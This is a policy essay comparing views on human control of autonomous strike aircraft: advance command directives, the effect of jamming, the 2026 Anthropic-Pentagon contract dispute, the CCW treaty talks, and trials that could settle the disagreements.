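The United States accepts that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" before launch, and critics object that the phrase sets no minimum. One argument for the US position is that a strike commander may understand the war, the intelligence and the rules better than an operator looking at one picture. Tests and legal reviews also show how the aircraft is likely to behave, and limits on time, area and targets keep it close to what the commander intended. However, judgment before launch works only for situations the commander and the testers foresaw.

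Hepworth and colleagues want to replace "meaningful human control", the phrase campaigners prefer, with "meaningful human command". They define control as an operator directly supervising a system and being able to intervene. Their idea of command comes from the military practice of mission command. A leader explains the purpose of a mission and how much risk is acceptable, then leaves subordinates, which would include the machine, to work out how to achieve it.

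A table in their own review shows where the analogy is weakest by listing whether each principle of mission command applies to machines. Risk acceptance and competence get a "yes", mutual trust gets a "no", and shared understanding, the commander's intent, orders and disciplined initiative get "yes and no". But commanders can leave human subordinates alone largely because the subordinates understand what the commander wants. If a pilot sent to keep a flotilla out of a strait found it heading home, the pilot would probably hold fire and ask for instructions. Software that received the same order as four targets and a search area might attack.

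Devitt proposes something more concrete, an advance control directive modelled on the medical advance directive, in which patients record what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Commanders would likewise record their decisions in advance for periods when an aircraft is out of contact, or when events move too fast or too slowly for a person to follow. They would first rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other specialists, slowing down the fast parts and speeding up the dull ones. For a carrier strike, they might skip most of the transit and spend a day on different versions of the last ten minutes.

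Devitt's list of contents includes the aircraft's capabilities and weaknesses, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and risk preferences, and who is responsible for what. A directive for one attack on a frigate might contain these orders:

- Attack only the frigate the operator selected, and only if the sensors have tracked it without a break.
- Don't attack if another vessel is within three nautical miles.
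- Make no more than one attack, and none after 14:30.
- If any condition fails, return to the ship.
- Save all images and send them when the link recovers.

Devitt's proposal would give investigators a signed record of what the commander had considered. It would also make commanders answer for what an autonomous system fails to do, such as when it passes a stranded boat without helping. Devitt argues only that a military that considers an autonomous weapon justified should have a directive explaining why, and the proposal doesn't endorse any particular weapon.

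The medical precedent has a weakness. Devitt acknowledges extensive evidence that advance care directives often fail to affect the outcomes that matter, because illness doesn't follow the plan. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to functions they are able to plan for, and that it won't change its mind about the agreement. This reply is incomplete, because an aircraft that follows its directive exactly may fail to detect that the directive plainly doesn't fit the situation, which a doctor may notice.

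A directive can also rely on the wrong measurement. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The figure measures how well the image fits the software's model, which may have little to do with what is there. An order to attack at 95 percent confidence would give the enemy a reason to build decoys that exceed that threshold.

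As in the flotilla example, approval before launch counts as a decision about the ship that is finally hit only if the aircraft has tracked that ship throughout. A commander's order authorising attacks on any warship in an area might be lawful, but it is a decision about a category of target and a level of risk, not about any particular ship.

### When the link is jammed or time runs out

Hepworth and colleagues also argue against constant human control on military grounds. An intelligent enemy will try to disrupt communications, so a system that depends on a continuous, high-capacity link is fragile. Militaries also want AI so they can sense, decide and act faster than the enemy, and direct human control gives up that advantage. Hepworth and colleagues conclude that authority has to move from the operator to the machine, within limits set by a commander.

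The argument that human approval takes too long is weak for attacks on ships. If an operator takes a minute to study a picture, a warship at 30 knots moves only half a nautical mile. The aircraft covers 7.5 nautical miles at 450 knots, which may be dangerous near the ship's missiles, but it can often send the picture from further away. The argument is much stronger for shooting down incoming missiles, and US policy already makes exceptions for that. The ICRC adds that an attacker can't use a weapon's speed as an excuse for skipping precautions that another weapon would have allowed.

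Jamming is the more serious objection, because if every aircraft must have live approval, an enemy could stop an attack without shooting anything down. The aircraft may therefore need to act on an earlier human decision, but jamming does not make it necessary for the aircraft to choose its own target. A navy can delegate the flying and evasion while people keep the choice of target, although Hepworth and colleagues treat delegation as a single step.

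Sending one picture for approval also takes far less data than flying by remote control. A 100-kilobyte image would take about 80 seconds to send at 10 kilobits per second, a rate far too low for useful video. Some links too poor for continuous control could therefore still carry a picture and an approval. The aircraft would have to transmit, which might reveal its position. Heavy enough jamming would block even this small amount of data.

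If an aircraft starts choosing its own targets when it loses contact, an enemy who knows this can trigger the change by jamming its link. The enemy could jam the aircraft near decoys to waste its weapons, or near neutral ships to cause an incident. An aircraft that becomes more cautious when it loses contact gives the enemy less to exploit.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

Early in 2026 the same disagreement arose over Anthropic's contract to supply its Claude models to the Pentagon. Anthropic ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded the right to use them for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on February 26. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that current AI wasn't reliable enough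 to run them and would endanger troops and civilians. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

On February 27 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures on March 26, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation while it considered a parallel case.

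Anthropic and the Pentagon were partly arguing about different things. Better software could remove Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons, which was about reliability, but it would not settle the Pentagon's argument about who sets the limits. The phrase "any lawful purpose" covers more than officials said they wanted, because US policy permits fully autonomous weapons with senior approval. The Navy wants to be able to use other companies' mission software on its carrier aircraft, so a supplier of that software could one day ask for a restriction like Anthropic's.

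### The UN talks after the 2026 review conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The December version of the *Rolling text* (2025), drafted by a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the target parameters beforehand. It would therefore cover an aircraft ordered to attack anything that matches an enemy destroyer.

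The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the American term, "judgement", with the campaigners' term, "control". It doesn't require a person to approve each attack. It says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks, and should ensure that the weapon can be deactivated in time or can disable itself. It also says the system shouldn't significantly change its own mission limits without a person's involvement. A carrier aircraft that searched for and attacked warships in a small area for half an hour could probably comply.

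Supporters of a stronger text object to the emphasis on legal compliance. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a ban on weapons that target people, warned in August that this emphasis could downplay meaningful human control. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, a few participants wanted the text to say that people must always keep judgment and control over a weapon's critical functions.

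The December text had also restricted these weapons to military objects, but the July 2026 version dropped that limit. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked that the weapons be limited to objectives that are military by nature and that targeting people be banned. It still considered the draft strong enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

The review conference in Geneva ended on November 21, 2026, without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and postponed the decision on whether it will be binding. According to JURIST, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names only Russia as having blocked negotiations. The convention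 works by consensus, so one country could have blocked them alone.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the outcome as a "significant step forward", while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. The Navy wants its armed prototypes to fly within two years of a contract, so they could be flying before states decide what form the text will take.

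### Where the sides part, and what evidence could settle

The table applies the main positions to a carrier aircraft. "Command in advance" combines the American view with the proposals for human command, whose supporters may differ on details.

| What the aircraft does | Approval of each attack | ICRC | Command in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks after an operator studies a picture and approves | Acceptable | Outside its proposed rules | Acceptable, but vulnerable to jamming |
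| Loses contact, then attacks a ship that an operator selected and its sensors tracked throughout | Not acceptable | Probably outside its proposed rules | Acceptable |
| Hunts enemy warships in a small area of empty ocean | Not acceptable | Possible, with strict limits and predictable software | Acceptable if the orders cover it |
| Hunts enemy warships in a shipping lane | Not acceptable | Not acceptable, because civilian ships are present | Depends on the risk the commander may accept |
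| Hunts enemy merchant ships with military cargo | Not acceptable | Not acceptable, because they aren't military by nature | Depends on the orders and the law |

Trials could settle much of this dispute. The Navy could measure how often a single picture gets through under jamming, how long sensors can follow one ship through traffic, and how often the software mistakes a merchant ship or neutral frigate for an enemy. It could also compare how many bad targets operators reject when they have ten seconds and when they have two minutes. If the extra time caught hardly any more errors, the practical case for live approval would be much weaker. If small pictures nearly always got through, jamming would be a much weaker argument against requiring that approval.

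If trials showed that software made fewer mistakes than experienced crews, Anthropic's stated objection would largely disappear. The ICRC would be less concerned about predictability but would still hold that people have to make the legal judgment. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would have no reason to change their mind, because that objection doesn't depend on the error rate.

Even exact figures would not settle how much human control is needed. In a hypothetical attack, a navy sends 20 aircraft against 20 enemy warships, and jamming cuts eight of the aircraft off from their human controllers. If those eight turn back, their targets survive and may fire on the carrier. If they continue, and the software picks the wrong ship one time in ten, they will hit on average about seven more enemy warships and 0.8 of an unintended ship. A trial could measure that error rate, but someone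 would still have to judge whether hitting seven warships justifies the risk of hitting a ferry.
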